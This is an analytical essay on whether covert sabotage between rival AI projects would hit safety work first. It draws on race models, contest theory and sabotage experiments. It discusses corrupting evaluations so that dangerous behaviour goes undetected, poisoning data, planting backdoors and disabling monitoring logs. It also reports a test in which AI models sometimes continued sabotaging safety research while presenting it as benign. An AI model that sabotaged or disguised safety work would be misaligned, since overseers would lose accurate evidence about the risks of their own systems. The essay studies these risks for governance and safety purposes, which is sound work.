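# Would covert sabotage between rival AI projects degrade safety work first?

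## What it would mean for sabotage to hit safety work first

Covert sabotage between AI projects is secret, deniable damage that one project, or a state acting for it, does to a rival's work through a cyberattack or an insider. A frontier AI project is a company or government programme that builds general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in the world, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Some strategists expect governments to threaten sabotage to hold back each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats this as one of four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Its open research questions include which methods states would use and how well those methods would work.

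It is unclear which part of a rival project sabotage would damage most. Most of a frontier project works on making its models more capable, while a much smaller part works on finding out whether they are dangerous and keeping them under control. Sabotage that mainly slowed a rival down might give everyone some more time, but if it mainly damaged safety work, the rival would move nearly as fast as before and be less able to tell what it had built. No attack by one frontier project on another's safety work has become public, so all the evidence is indirect and easy to misread without fairly exact definitions.

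### What an AI project consists of

To build a model, developers first collect and filter an enormous amount of data. In pre-training, software feeds the data to the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training takes fewer chips and more human labour. Developers reward the outputs they want, penalise the ones they don't, test the result and repeat. Training and the research behind it are capability work.

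Safety work means evaluation, monitoring and alignment. Evaluators test what a model can do and tends to do, for instance whether it would help someone make a weapon. Monitoring covers the requests customers send and the actions of the AI agents a company runs on its own systems. Alignment is research and training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend.

| Activity | Staff | Code | Data | Computing power |
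|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers, engineers, data workers | Training software, cluster management | Web-scale text and images, human feedback | Very large, in runs of weeks or months |
| Evaluation | Test designers, subject experts, outside testers | Test software, automatic graders | Question sets, held-back tasks, transcripts | Bursts, mostly around a release |
| Monitoring | Analysts, security staff | Classifiers, logging systems | Records of requests and agent actions | Continuous, growing with use |
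| Alignment | Researchers | Post-training software, tools for studying a model's internals | Human feedback, examples of bad behaviour | Experiments on copies of the model |

Anthropic does not keep a separate set of chips for safety work. Its stock-market filing, quoted by the economist Li Gan in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that managers plan "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that, by the company's own estimate, safety work took about 6% of its research computing in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026.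 Gan notes that this figure rests on best-effort labels.

Better labels would only partly help, because the line between safety and capability work is blurry. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish how they use their chips. They would count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also helps safety, which would reclassify a good deal of alignment research. In their example, a company uses 4% of its computing for classifiers that catch misuse, 4% for research with little effect on capability, and 64% for capability research.

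Safety work also shares staff with the rest of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a model into research and engineering, and the engineers who keep the infrastructure running support every team. AI agents increasingly do too. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate of Claude's role. An attacker who corrupted those agents could spoil both a training experiment and a safety test.

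Safety and capabilities work share chips, power, cluster software and model weights, so damage to any of these affects both. An attacker can single out safety work only by targeting what is specific to it: test sets, graders, misuse classifiers, logs of agent behaviour and a few small teams. When shared resources are damaged, safety work suffers disproportionately only if managers cut its share of what is left.

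### What counts as covert sabotage

Covert sabotage damages a project and can leave the victim unsure what it has lost and whom to blame. If a training run goes badly, for example, the victim may not know whether an enemy caused it. An open attack, such as a missile strike on a data centre, also does damage but gives up deniability, because the victim knows what it has lost and roughly who did it. Stealing a model's weights is a different problem, since the victim still has a working model. However, the same intruder may steal first and sabotage later, and the victim may not know at the time which is happening.

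An AI model might also sabotage research without a rival's involvement. For *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested four Anthropic models as research agents in 297 scenarios and found no unprompted sabotage. When testers placed the models in scenarios where sabotage was already under way, three of the four sometimes continued it, including Claude Mythos Preview in 7% of cases. These results concern a model's own motives, so they don't show what a rival company or state would choose to do. But they bear on how sabotaged safety research might look to the people who rely on it, because Mythos Preview usually presented its work as benign when it continued the sabotage. The models could also tell the scenarios from real use when asked, which makes the lack of unprompted sabotage less reassuring.

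### Four routes to a lopsided loss

The most direct way for sabotage to hit safety work first is for the saboteur to target it deliberately. A rival might corrupt a competitor's tests so that the competitor's next model fails in public, or fails internally and is never released. It is at least as easy to imagine a saboteur sparing safety work. One who fears a more capable competitor will want to hit the training run, and a state that fears any AI escaping control has good reason to leave the other side's safety team alone. If intruders could reach both the training cluster and the evaluation systems but brought tools that worked only on evaluation, that would be strong evidence of targeting. Intruders with the same access who left the safety systems alone would be evidence against it. Damage to monitoring is weaker evidence of targeting, since a thief may switch off the logs only to hide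 the theft.

An attacker with no interest in safety work may still harm it most if it is less well guarded or its faults are harder to notice. In theory, the argument about faults is fairly strong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes alignment as a problem of proving absence, in which researchers have to show that a model will not do something, whereas capability researchers show that it can. Sabotaging a capability test usually lowers the scores, which leads someone to look for the cause. But if a test for dangerous behaviour is sabotaged so that it finds nothing, the result looks the same as a working test of a safe model.

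Outside checks might catch the error, but they seem to be rare. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack test of its main claim. Ten papers read by one person are very thin evidence, but even the top of the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only about 28%. A safeguard (a test, control or restriction on a model) can also be missing by accident while everything else works. Anthropic disclosed, in an account that Webull carried, that people had once used its models without the safeguards it requires against biological risks. The company found no misuse but accepted that there might be similar gaps elsewhere.

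However, faults in training can also go unnoticed. Data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly, need not lower any score that developers watch. A training run that lasts for months on a vast number of chips gives an attacker more places and more time to interfere than an evaluation, which is shorter and which staff can rerun. The cleanest way to settle the matter would be to plant comparable faults in both kinds of work and see how many the staff find, and how fast. Faults lasting longer in safety work would support the exposure route, while equal or quicker detection there would count against it.

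Safety work can also suffer when it isn't attacked, because the victim may cut it to protect other work. After an attack, managers who can't keep everything running must decide which functions to keep or restore first. They might move chips and engineers from safety to the damaged training run, or skip tests to keep a release date. But safety work has few resources to take, which limits the temptation. Gan's model of a lab starts with 50% of computing in capability research, 45% in serving customers and 5% in safety. With that split, a manager short of chips would gain far more by rationing service to customers. Dean and Larsen's example also has 7% of computing idle, some of it spare capacity that could cover a small loss before managers had to choose what to cut.

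A sabotaged project might instead do more safety work. People who have just found an intruder in their systems have reason to distrust their own model, and may test it again before going on. Records of chips, staff hours and completed tests from before and after the attack would show which happened, provided they could be compared with records from a similar project that wasn't attacked, since safety budgets also change for other reasons. A fall in safety's share that the comparison project did not match would support the idea that the victim sacrificed safety work, while a steady share or extra testing would count against it.

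The remaining route is lockdown, in which the victim tightens its secrecy and access rules and shuts out safety staff or outside evaluators (organisations that test a developer's models without being part of it). Secrecy can hinder them even without an attack. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. This was a mild case, because METR had seen the evidence and could publish its broadest conclusions, though other experts could not check how it reached them. A company that had just suffered a break-in might well decide not to show outsiders the evidence at all.

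However, strict access rules may burden capability staff more, since there are more of them and they work with the weights and training code all day. Some security measures also help safety work. For example, logs that help catch a spy can also help catch an AI agent doing something it shouldn't. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap acknowledges that the company may one day be a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers", but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* still includes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It is unclear whether that plan would survive a real attack. If evaluations stalled because evaluators lacked clearance while training stayed on schedule, that would suggest that lockdowns hurt safety work first. Evaluators keeping their access through a security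 crisis would be evidence against this.

The routes can also combine. An attack on shared chips that harmed safety work and training equally could lead managers to take money from the safety budget the next week and shut out the evaluators the week after. Safety work could then suffer most even though the saboteur targeted only training.

### Measuring the loss

Relative loss is the share of its safety work that a project loses, divided by the share of its capability work that it loses. A value above 1 means the project loses proportionally more safety work than capability work.

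A hypothetical project has 100 units of computing, 10 for safety work and 90 for capability work, and an attack destroys 8 of them. If managers spread the damage evenly, safety work loses 0.8 units and capability work loses 7.2. Each loses 8% of its computing, so relative loss (safety's percentage loss divided by capability's) is 1. If safety work instead loses 5 of the 8 units, it loses 50% of its computing while capability work loses 3 units, or 3.3%, and relative loss is 15.

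The size of the attack drops out of the calculation. If safety holds a share $s$ of the computing and takes a share $a$ of the damage, then

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{a/(1-a)}{s/(1-s)}.$$

Relative loss depends only on the mismatch between how resources are split and how the damage is split, and when $s$ is small, a slight mismatch has a large effect. If safety has 6 units, which is close to Anthropic's estimate for research computing, instead of 10, and still absorbs 5 units of damage, it loses 83% while other work loses about 3%. The relative loss is then about 26. At 6 units, safety work loses a larger fraction than other work whenever it absorbs more than about half a unit of the 8.

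This sensitivity is a reason to quote the ratio together with the losses behind it. If safety loses one unit out of ten and capability loses none, relative loss is infinite, which greatly exaggerates the damage. The ratio also applies to only one resource at a time. A project could lose half its evaluators and none of its chips, and there is no obvious way to convert between the two.

Research also may not slow in proportion to the computing it loses. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing and that the rest rises with the square root of it; the pace of capability research also rises with the square root of its computing. On those assumptions, halving safety computing reduces safety learning by about 15%, and a 3.3% cut slows capability research by about 1.7%. The safety loss is then a little under 9 times the capability loss, compared with 15 times when measured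 in computing. An even 8% cut would slow capability research about twice as much as safety learning. These curves are assumptions, and Gan uses the safety curve only to estimate what extra computing would add, so applying it to lost computing goes beyond its original use. Still, a relative loss of 1 in computing could correspond to a relative loss far from 1 in research.

"First" can also mean earliest, and the work hit earliest may not lose the largest share. If an attacker wiped a set of safety tests on Monday and staff restored it from a backup by Friday, safety work would be hit first but lose almost nothing. If an attack crippled a training run in March and managers quietly cut the evaluation budget in June to make up the time, capability work would be hit first but safety work might lose more. The proportion lost usually affects how dangerous a model is more than the order does. But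 even a small loss of safety work may be dangerous if the project releases a model during the week when monitoring is down.

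## What theory predicts about the saboteur's target and the victim's response

A saboteur's target depends on its aims, and the best-known theory of those aims concerns states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that if one state tries to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, the others will disable the project before it succeeds, because that state might either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and have everyone else at its mercy. Hendrycks and his coauthors most want to deter projects that hand AI research over to AI systems entirely, because progress could then outrun both human supervision and foreign competitors.

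### An escalation ladder with no rung for safety work

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder that runs from spying, through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, to missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. On the sabotage rung, attackers degrade training runs, make chips fail more often or steal model weights. They might also poison training data, corrupt the weights or bribe and blackmail insiders. Sabotage of training can be hard to detect because training results are hard to predict even when nobody interferes.

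Every attack on the ladder hits training or the resources that training shares with safety work, and none is aimed at evaluation, monitoring or alignment. This is only weak evidence that states would spare safety work, since Hendrycks and colleagues were listing ways to stop a whole project. In a separate discussion of how to control AI, they point out that testing and control research use computing that could otherwise speed up development, and that rivalry between states can make safeguards a lower priority. But the ladder ranks attacks by how openly hostile they are, not by how they would affect the victim's safeguards.

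Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that threats of sabotage would deter anyone, because AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, unlike a nuclear attack, and because a victim might rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. The poor visibility matters most for the choice of target, since a state that can't tell how capable a rival's model is probably can't tell which of the rival's servers run the safety tests either. Wildeford and Delaney also write that the United States might defy the threats by hardening its AI projects, promising massive retaliation, and making it difficult for an enemy to tell how far its AI has advanced. That last policy is close to a lockdown, and it would tend to keep out external evaluators as well as spies.

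Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because a state would act to stop a dangerous project, not to punish an attack. They want states to tie their threats to the riskiest ways of building AI, so that rivals choose safer ones. If this worked, the threat of sabotage could improve safety without anyone carrying it out. But covert sabotage communicates that threat poorly, because a developer that blames a failed training run on bad luck has no reason to change its methods, and one that suspects sabotage may not know which of its activities prompted it.

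Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, leaving less for research and development. They count this in favour of MAIM because it slows the racer. But research and development includes safety work, and the racer's managers would decide how much of the money for protection came from the safety budget.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium in a world where states threaten each other with sabotage, and as high if the US government races for dominance or companies carry on much as they do now. They see slower development as the advantage of the sabotage world, but it helps most if someone uses the time to make AI safer. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney explicitly values a negotiated slowdown partly by the chance of solving alignment in the extra time. Delaney puts the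 probability that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25%. If the attacks held back alignment as much as training, those six months would be worth much less than they appear.

### From motive to target

The argument that a state afraid of an escaped AI would protect itself by sparing its rival's safety team has two weaknesses. The first is that alignment research may depend on capability research. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this dependence as an argument that supporters of racing use, though they oppose racing themselves. Alignment researchers need highly capable models to study, because findings from weaker ones may not carry over, and they may come to use such models as research assistants. A saboteur who ruined a training run could not then spare the safety team, which would lose the model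 it was waiting for. Capability work should still lose more, because the safety team could keep working with existing models.

The other weakness is that the same state may fear a rival that keeps control of its AI. Good alignment work makes the rival's AI more dependable, including as a weapon. If a government thought domination by its enemy was worse than an AI catastrophe, it would have a reason to want that work to fail. That preference is extreme, because the catastrophe would harm the saboteur too. But Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a high risk of losing control.

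A saboteur who only wants delay should attack training or the computing behind it. A crude attack might not achieve much, because developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Slow, subtle damage would set them back further. If a company won't release a model until it has passed safety tests, disrupting the tests is an easier way to delay the release. But the company could still use the model internally for AI research, which is what a government following MAIM would want to stop. Attacking the tests therefore makes more sense for a commercial rival that wants to reach customers first.

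Other saboteurs might want the victim to distrust its own models. Delaney suggests that China could make the United States unwilling to use American models for sensitive work by planting a backdoor (a hidden weakness that lets an attacker control a model) in them, or by merely claiming to have done so. The victim would then have good reason to test more, but extra testing for one fault can crowd out testing for others. Suppose a team of ten evaluators gains two people after such a claim and assigns six of its members to search for the backdoor. That leaves six people for the team's ordinary work, 40% fewer than before. A false claim could have this effect without the attacker breaking into any system.

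A saboteur has the strongest reason to attack safety work deliberately when it has planted a real fault and wants it to stay hidden until a crisis. The obvious step is to tamper only with the tests that could reveal the fault, so the damage to safety work would be serious but narrow. But breaking into a second system gives the victim roughly twice as many chances to catch the saboteur, and it may be easier to plant a fault that the existing tests would miss anyway.

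All of these inferences assume that saboteurs can hit what they aim at. If they can't, the damage depends on which systems they can reach. For example, in a project with 20 equally important systems, 2 for safety work and 18 for capability work, an attack that knocks out one system at random has a one in ten chance of removing half the safety systems and a nine in ten chance of removing one eighteenth of the capability systems. Both kinds of work lose 5% on average, so the relative loss is 1, but safety work's losses are rarer and larger. If a safety system is twice as easy to reach as a capability system, the average losses become about 9% for safety work and 4.5% for capability work, and the relative loss is 2. When saboteurs have poor aim, relative loss depends only on how much easier safety systems are to reach than capability systems, whatever the motive.

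### The victim's choice between caution and speed

The victim's response matters as much as the attack, and the standard way to analyze it is with a simple model of a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, so more safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

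A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone can see everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the follower can win only by going below $s - \Delta$. Winning is then worth just under $s - \Delta$ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it accepts defeat, it gets $(1 - e)s$. It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

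$$s - \Delta \le (1 - e)s, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the follower, and can't have more than 1, so it chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, state the same result with the payoffs written out. The formula also agrees with the disaster risk that Armstrong and colleagues report. They draw the capabilities of $n$ teams uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$, so the average gap between the top two is $\mu/(n+1)$. If $\mu$ is less than $e$, dividing that gap by $e$ gives an average safety level of $\mu/(e(n+1))$. The disaster risk is one minus this figure.

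The leader could also get stuck at a lower safety level, anywhere down to $\Delta$, if the follower threatened to win at a safety level so low that it would regret winning. The formula gives the highest level in that range, which is the only one left if the follower makes no such threats. Both ends of the range rise and fall with the lead, so allowing for these lower levels doesn't change the direction of the results.

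Sabotage enters the model by changing the lead. The table shows what happens when enmity is 0.8 and the leader starts 0.6 ahead.

| Damage to capability | Lead afterwards | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Follower loses 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| Leader loses 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Leader loses 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader loses 1.0 | 0.4, for the former follower | 0.5 |

A blow to the follower makes the outcome safer, because a larger lead lets the leader be more cautious. A moderate blow to the leader halves the safety level, and one that leaves the teams exactly tied reduces it to zero. A heavier blow lets safety recover, because the former follower now has a lead of its own. After a blow of 1.0, the winner's safety level is back to 0.5, but the winner is now the former follower. The victim has abandoned nearly all its caution, with a safety level of just 0.1, the point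 at which it is barely losing.

A third competitor would limit the benefit of sabotaging the follower. If the leader has a capability of 2.0 and the next two teams have 1.4 and 1.3, reducing the second team's capability by 0.3 makes the third team the new follower. The lead rises only from 0.6 to 0.7, so most of the damage does not improve safety.

The model also gives a rough prediction of how much more safety falls than capability. If the leader's capability drops from 2.0 to 1.7, a loss of 15%, its safety level falls by 50%, or about 3.3 times as much. This ratio equals the leader's capability divided by its lead, both measured before the blow, as long as the lead was no longer than $e$ and the blow leaves the leader ahead. The ratio is always at least 1 and is largest in close races. Safety level in the model is a chance of success, not an amount of staff or computing, so the ratio isn't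 a forecast of budget cuts. But it does show how a victim could reduce its caution proportionally more than its capability fell, even if nobody attacked its safety work.

A long lead or low enmity can keep a sabotaged leader from cutting safety. With enmity at 0.8, a leader that is 1.0 ahead can lose 0.2 before it gives up any safety. If enmity is only 0.3, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can lose half its lead and stay fully cautious. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note that being first isn't always such an advantage in business, since later entrants can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. Where that is true, coming second is less of a loss, so a sabotaged company has less reason to hurry. Bova and colleagues show that a pledge to give away part of the winnings would have a similar effect, because it narrows the gap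 between winning and losing.

The basic calculation leaves out the possibility that sabotage itself raises enmity. If the attack on the follower in the table also raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, the leader's safety level would be 0.7, which is lower than before the attack. Even a smaller rise, to anything above about 0.93, would wipe out the safety gain the attack would otherwise bring.

### When the damage is secret

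The calculation so far assumes that both teams know what the attack has done, which fits covert sabotage badly. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability. With two teams and enmity at 0.8, a team below the maximum safety level sets its safety level at its capability divided by 1.8. A team whose capability falls from 1.2 to 0.9 therefore cuts its safety level from 0.67 to 0.5. Capability and safety both fall by 25%, so relative loss is 1. This holds whether or not the team was ahead, because it doesn't know its rival's capability. If teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level, and a hidden loss of capability doesn't change that level.

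So the less teams know, the less sabotage distorts their choices. This fits the paper's broader finding that the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

The paper doesn't consider a worse possibility, that the teams might be confident but wrong about their relative capabilities. Suppose the follower secretly destroys 0.3 of the capability of the leader that is 0.6 ahead and has a safety level of 0.75. The leader, unaware of the damage, stays at 0.75, so the follower wins by choosing a safety level just below 0.45. The leader hasn't cut its safety work, but it has lost the race to a less careful rival.

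If a third party did the damage and neither team noticed, the result would be worse still. Before the attack, the follower has a safety level of 0.15 and falls just short of winning. Once the leader has secretly lost 0.3, the follower wins by accident at that level, and the chance of success drops from 0.75 to 0.15. These results follow from the model's payoffs, but they depend on teams never revising the safety level they first choose. Real developers test and retrain repeatedly, and a leader whose model kept falling short of expectations would probably suspect something was wrong well before the end.

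### What the race model leaves out

In the model, a team chooses its safety level freely and always gets the level it chooses. No attack can spoil a test or mislead an evaluator, so the model describes only a victim that trades caution for speed. It leaves out weaker defences, hidden faults in tests, lockdowns, and victims that become more cautious because they have found an intruder.

Direct damage to safety work is simple to add to the model, and the result supports the idea that most rivals would avoid causing it. At a safety level of 0.75 and enmity of 0.8, the losing team gets a payoff of 0.15. If it secretly ruined a third of the leader's precautions, the leader's chance of success would fall to 0.5 and the loser's payoff to 0.1. The saboteur would also be no closer to winning, since the leader had already given up speed to take those precautions. Only a team with enmity above 1, which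 would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, gains from such an attack. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity that high from their model.

Sabotaging safety work can slow down a rival that notices the damage and insists on repairing it. Rebuilding tests takes time, and in a race lost time is equivalent to lost capability. A careless developer would not be slowed, because it would go ahead without the tests. A saboteur who understood this would attack the safety work of whichever rival took it most seriously. This reasoning applies more to companies with firm rules about testing before release than to those with vague ones.

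The model also has a single finishing line, which real AI development may not have. Askell and colleagues discuss races that never end, in which companies compete to stay ahead. They cite earlier economic work to note that even in these races, a front-runner with a larger lead has less incentive to trade safety for speed. The main prediction thus doesn't depend on a one-off prize, although the exact numbers do. How real developers respond to rivals is an empirical question, and it can't be answered by choosing a value for $e$.

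### Which competitor draws the attack

The effect on safety depends heavily on who loses capability, so it matters whom saboteurs tend to attack. Economists have studied this in contest theory, which deals with people or firms competing for prizes. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), Edward Lazear considered workers who compete for a promotion and can either work harder or undermine a colleague. A worker's expected gain from sabotage is the size of the prize multiplied by the chance that the sabotage changes the result. Bigger pay gaps between winners and losers therefore encourage more sabotage, and Lazear argued that this is one reason for firms to keep pay more equal.

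When two contestants compete and luck plays some part in the outcome, lowering the other's score by a point is worth as much to the leader as to the one behind. It is usually worth most when they are level, because a small change is then most likely to decide the winner. If this applies to AI, sabotage should be most common in close races, where the race model predicts that leaders have already given up most of their caution. Attacks would then remove less safety in absolute terms than the worked example suggests, because there would be less to remove.

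With three or more contestants, the front-runner becomes the natural target. *Sabotage in Contests*, a 2015 survey by Subhasish Chowdhury and Oliver Gürtler, covers a number of models in which abler contestants attract more sabotage, and laboratory experiments have tested such predictions. Larger fields also weaken the incentive, because the saboteur bears the whole burden of an attack while every other contestant shares the benefit. This is mildly reassuring for AI. The targeting of front-runners is bad news, because a moderate blow to the leader is the most tempting attack according to contest theory and the most harmful one in the race model.

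However, contestants sabotage whatever decides the ranking. If developers compete on capability alone, contest theory implies that they have no reason to sabotage each other's safety work. Askell and colleagues argue that customers will find it hard to judge how safe a complex AI system is, which suggests that safety has a limited influence on sales. Safety would matter more to the competition if regulators, or a company's own rules, kept models off the market until they passed certain tests. The tests would then help decide who came first, so rivals would have more reason to sabotage them. This is an argument for protecting the systems that run the tests about as well as the ones that train the model, but not a good argument against requiring tests.

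### Shared disaster and the rush to deploy

In the race model, a team always has some reason to fear its own recklessness. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which this fear stops working as a restraint. Two states decide when to deploy a powerful AI of value $V$, at a cost $I$. It is safe with probability $\pi$, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each state $D$. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs for deploying first and for coming second are

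$$L = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = -(1-\pi)D.$$

The difference between them is $\pi V - I$. The catastrophe doesn't affect this difference, because a state suffers it whichever side deploys. Each state therefore prefers to go first once $V$ exceeds $I/\pi$, however bad the catastrophe would be. Deployment is worth the risk only at a higher value of $V$. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

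The result depends on Tan's comparison between deploying now and letting the other side deploy now, at the same level of risk. Sabotage that put the other side out of action would make waiting possible again. Tan similarly argues that a state whose monitoring confirms that its rival won't be ready for a long time can go back to weighing the risks properly. But a state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence when it learns that its rival is about to deploy. Sabotage could therefore make the saboteur more careful if it cripples the victim, but could make the victim desperate if it leaves the victim close behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model has much the same pattern, with safety lowest when the two sides are close together, though both models assume a large reward for being first.

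Tan also makes safety depend on time, which brings out a difference between delaying a project and damaging its safety work. The chance of a safe AI is

$$\pi = 1 - e^{-\lambda\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the time spent on safety research before deployment, $\lambda$ is how fast that research makes progress, and $e$ is now the mathematical constant and not enmity. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 a year. After two years the chance of a safe AI is 63%. An attack that delays deployment by six months but leaves safety research alone raises it to 71%. If an attack at the outset instead halves the rate of safety research and causes no delay, the chance after two years is only 39%, and it would take another two years to get back to 63%. Sabotage of training can make the victim's AI safer in this model, provided that the victim accepts the delay. A victim racing a rival may well refuse to.

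A state that believes its AI is safer than its rival's has an added incentive to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of success. If the harm is 100 and the chances are 70% and 60%, the premium is 10. If the state then secretly damages its rival's safety work and the rival's chance falls to 40%, the premium rises to 30. The saboteur knows that the rival's AI has become more dangerous, so it has a stronger reason to deploy its own AI before its safety research is complete. Sabotaging a rival's safety work could therefore shorten the time the saboteur spends on its own, even if the rival doesn't retaliate.

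Companies can also hold back under some conditions without a government forcing them to, and sabotage could disturb those conditions too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose AI becomes dangerous once the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold. The threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's readiness, rises at a steady rate. If the risk is high enough, the firms can settle into "pacing", in which the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Slower safety progress makes pacing harder to sustain and racing more likely.

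Both firms share the threshold, so damage to one firm's safety team would matter here only if it slowed safety progress across the field. If it did, the harm could be large. A leader that is 2 units above the threshold has to pause for four years if safety advances by 0.5 units a year, and for eight if it advances by 0.25. Its existing models go on creating risk throughout the pause. In the pacing arrangement, a firm that is behind always races to catch up, so an attack on a pausing leader's capability that knocks it into second place makes it stop pausing and start racing. This adds no danger at first, because the risk depends on the more advanced firm.

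Secrecy also makes pacing harder. When a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival can respond, and Fudenberg and Koh find that longer delays increase the temptation to break away. A firm that went into lockdown after an attack would lengthen that delay, even if it only meant to keep out the saboteur.

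## Experiments and war games

Economists have tested parts of contest theory by paying people to compete and giving them a way to harm their rivals. Experimenters can record every act of sabotage, which is usually hidden outside the laboratory, and measure how much of it a given prize leads to. The participants were students, not AI developers, and they couldn't choose between damaging a rival's main work and damaging its safety checks. The experiments still help explain when people turn to sabotage and how they work when they expect it from others.

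### Tournaments with sabotage

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) ran a game with 336 students in Germany, 192 of whom played its three main versions. Groups of one employer and three workers played for 30 rounds. The employer set the total pay and the gap between the winner's prize and what each loser got. Each worker then chose how much effort (0 to 100) and sabotage (0 to 50) to use. Each point of effort added one point to the worker's own output, and each point of sabotage took one point from the output of each of the two rivals. Both cost money, sabotage more than effort, and a random draw raised or lowered each worker's output by up to 60 points.

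Theory gives an exact prediction for this game. If all three workers behave alike and the prize gap is $\Delta$, an extra point of either effort or sabotage raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120, because luck ranges over 120 points. Effort of $x$ costs $x^2/70$ and sabotage of $y$ costs $y^2/20$. A selfish worker would increase each until the next point cost as much as it was expected to win:

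$$\frac{2x}{70} = \frac{\Delta}{120}, \qquad \frac{2y}{20} = \frac{\Delta}{120}.$$

This gives $x = 7\Delta/24$ and $y = \Delta/12$. At the largest gap in the game, 192, a worker should choose 56 points of effort and 16 of sabotage.

The students sabotaged each other more as the pay gap grew, but at only about half the predicted rate. Their effort rose at a little over a third of the predicted rate. They also sabotaged each other when there was no prize for winning. In the basic version, sabotage averaged 5.7 points under equal pay and 11.0 points when the winner earned more. Selfish students would have chosen zero under equal pay, since sabotage cost them money and gained them nothing.

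Wording and communication also affected sabotage. The basic instructions called the two choices A and B. When the experimenters called the second one sabotage, average sabotage fell from 9.5 points to 7.1. When they let all four players message each other, it fell to 4.4, partly because those groups often settled on generous equal pay, which left no prize to compete for. But by the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect, messages no longer made a detectable difference to sabotage. If AI developers come to believe that one of them is about to win permanently, they will be in a similar position, and friendly contact between them may do little to prevent sabotage.

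The workers in this game couldn't single out a rival. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, studied sabotage that people could aim at particular rivals. They had 160 students, in 20 sessions of eight, address letters and stuff envelopes for 30 minutes. The students then counted each other's envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the result made the same assessment, so the experimenters could measure how far the students had misreported each other's work.

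Some students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others could also win a $25 bonus for producing the most. In the version with the strongest temptation, rivals' counts and ratings of each student's work helped decide both the pay and the winner, so students could gain by marking each other down.

| Pay scheme | Envelopes per student | After the letter carrier's quality adjustment | As assessed by rivals |
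|---|---|---|---|
| Per envelope | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Per envelope, plus a bonus for the winner | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| The same, with rivals' assessments counting | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus alone raised output by about one envelope. Once rivals could cheat, output fell below what students had produced with no bonus.

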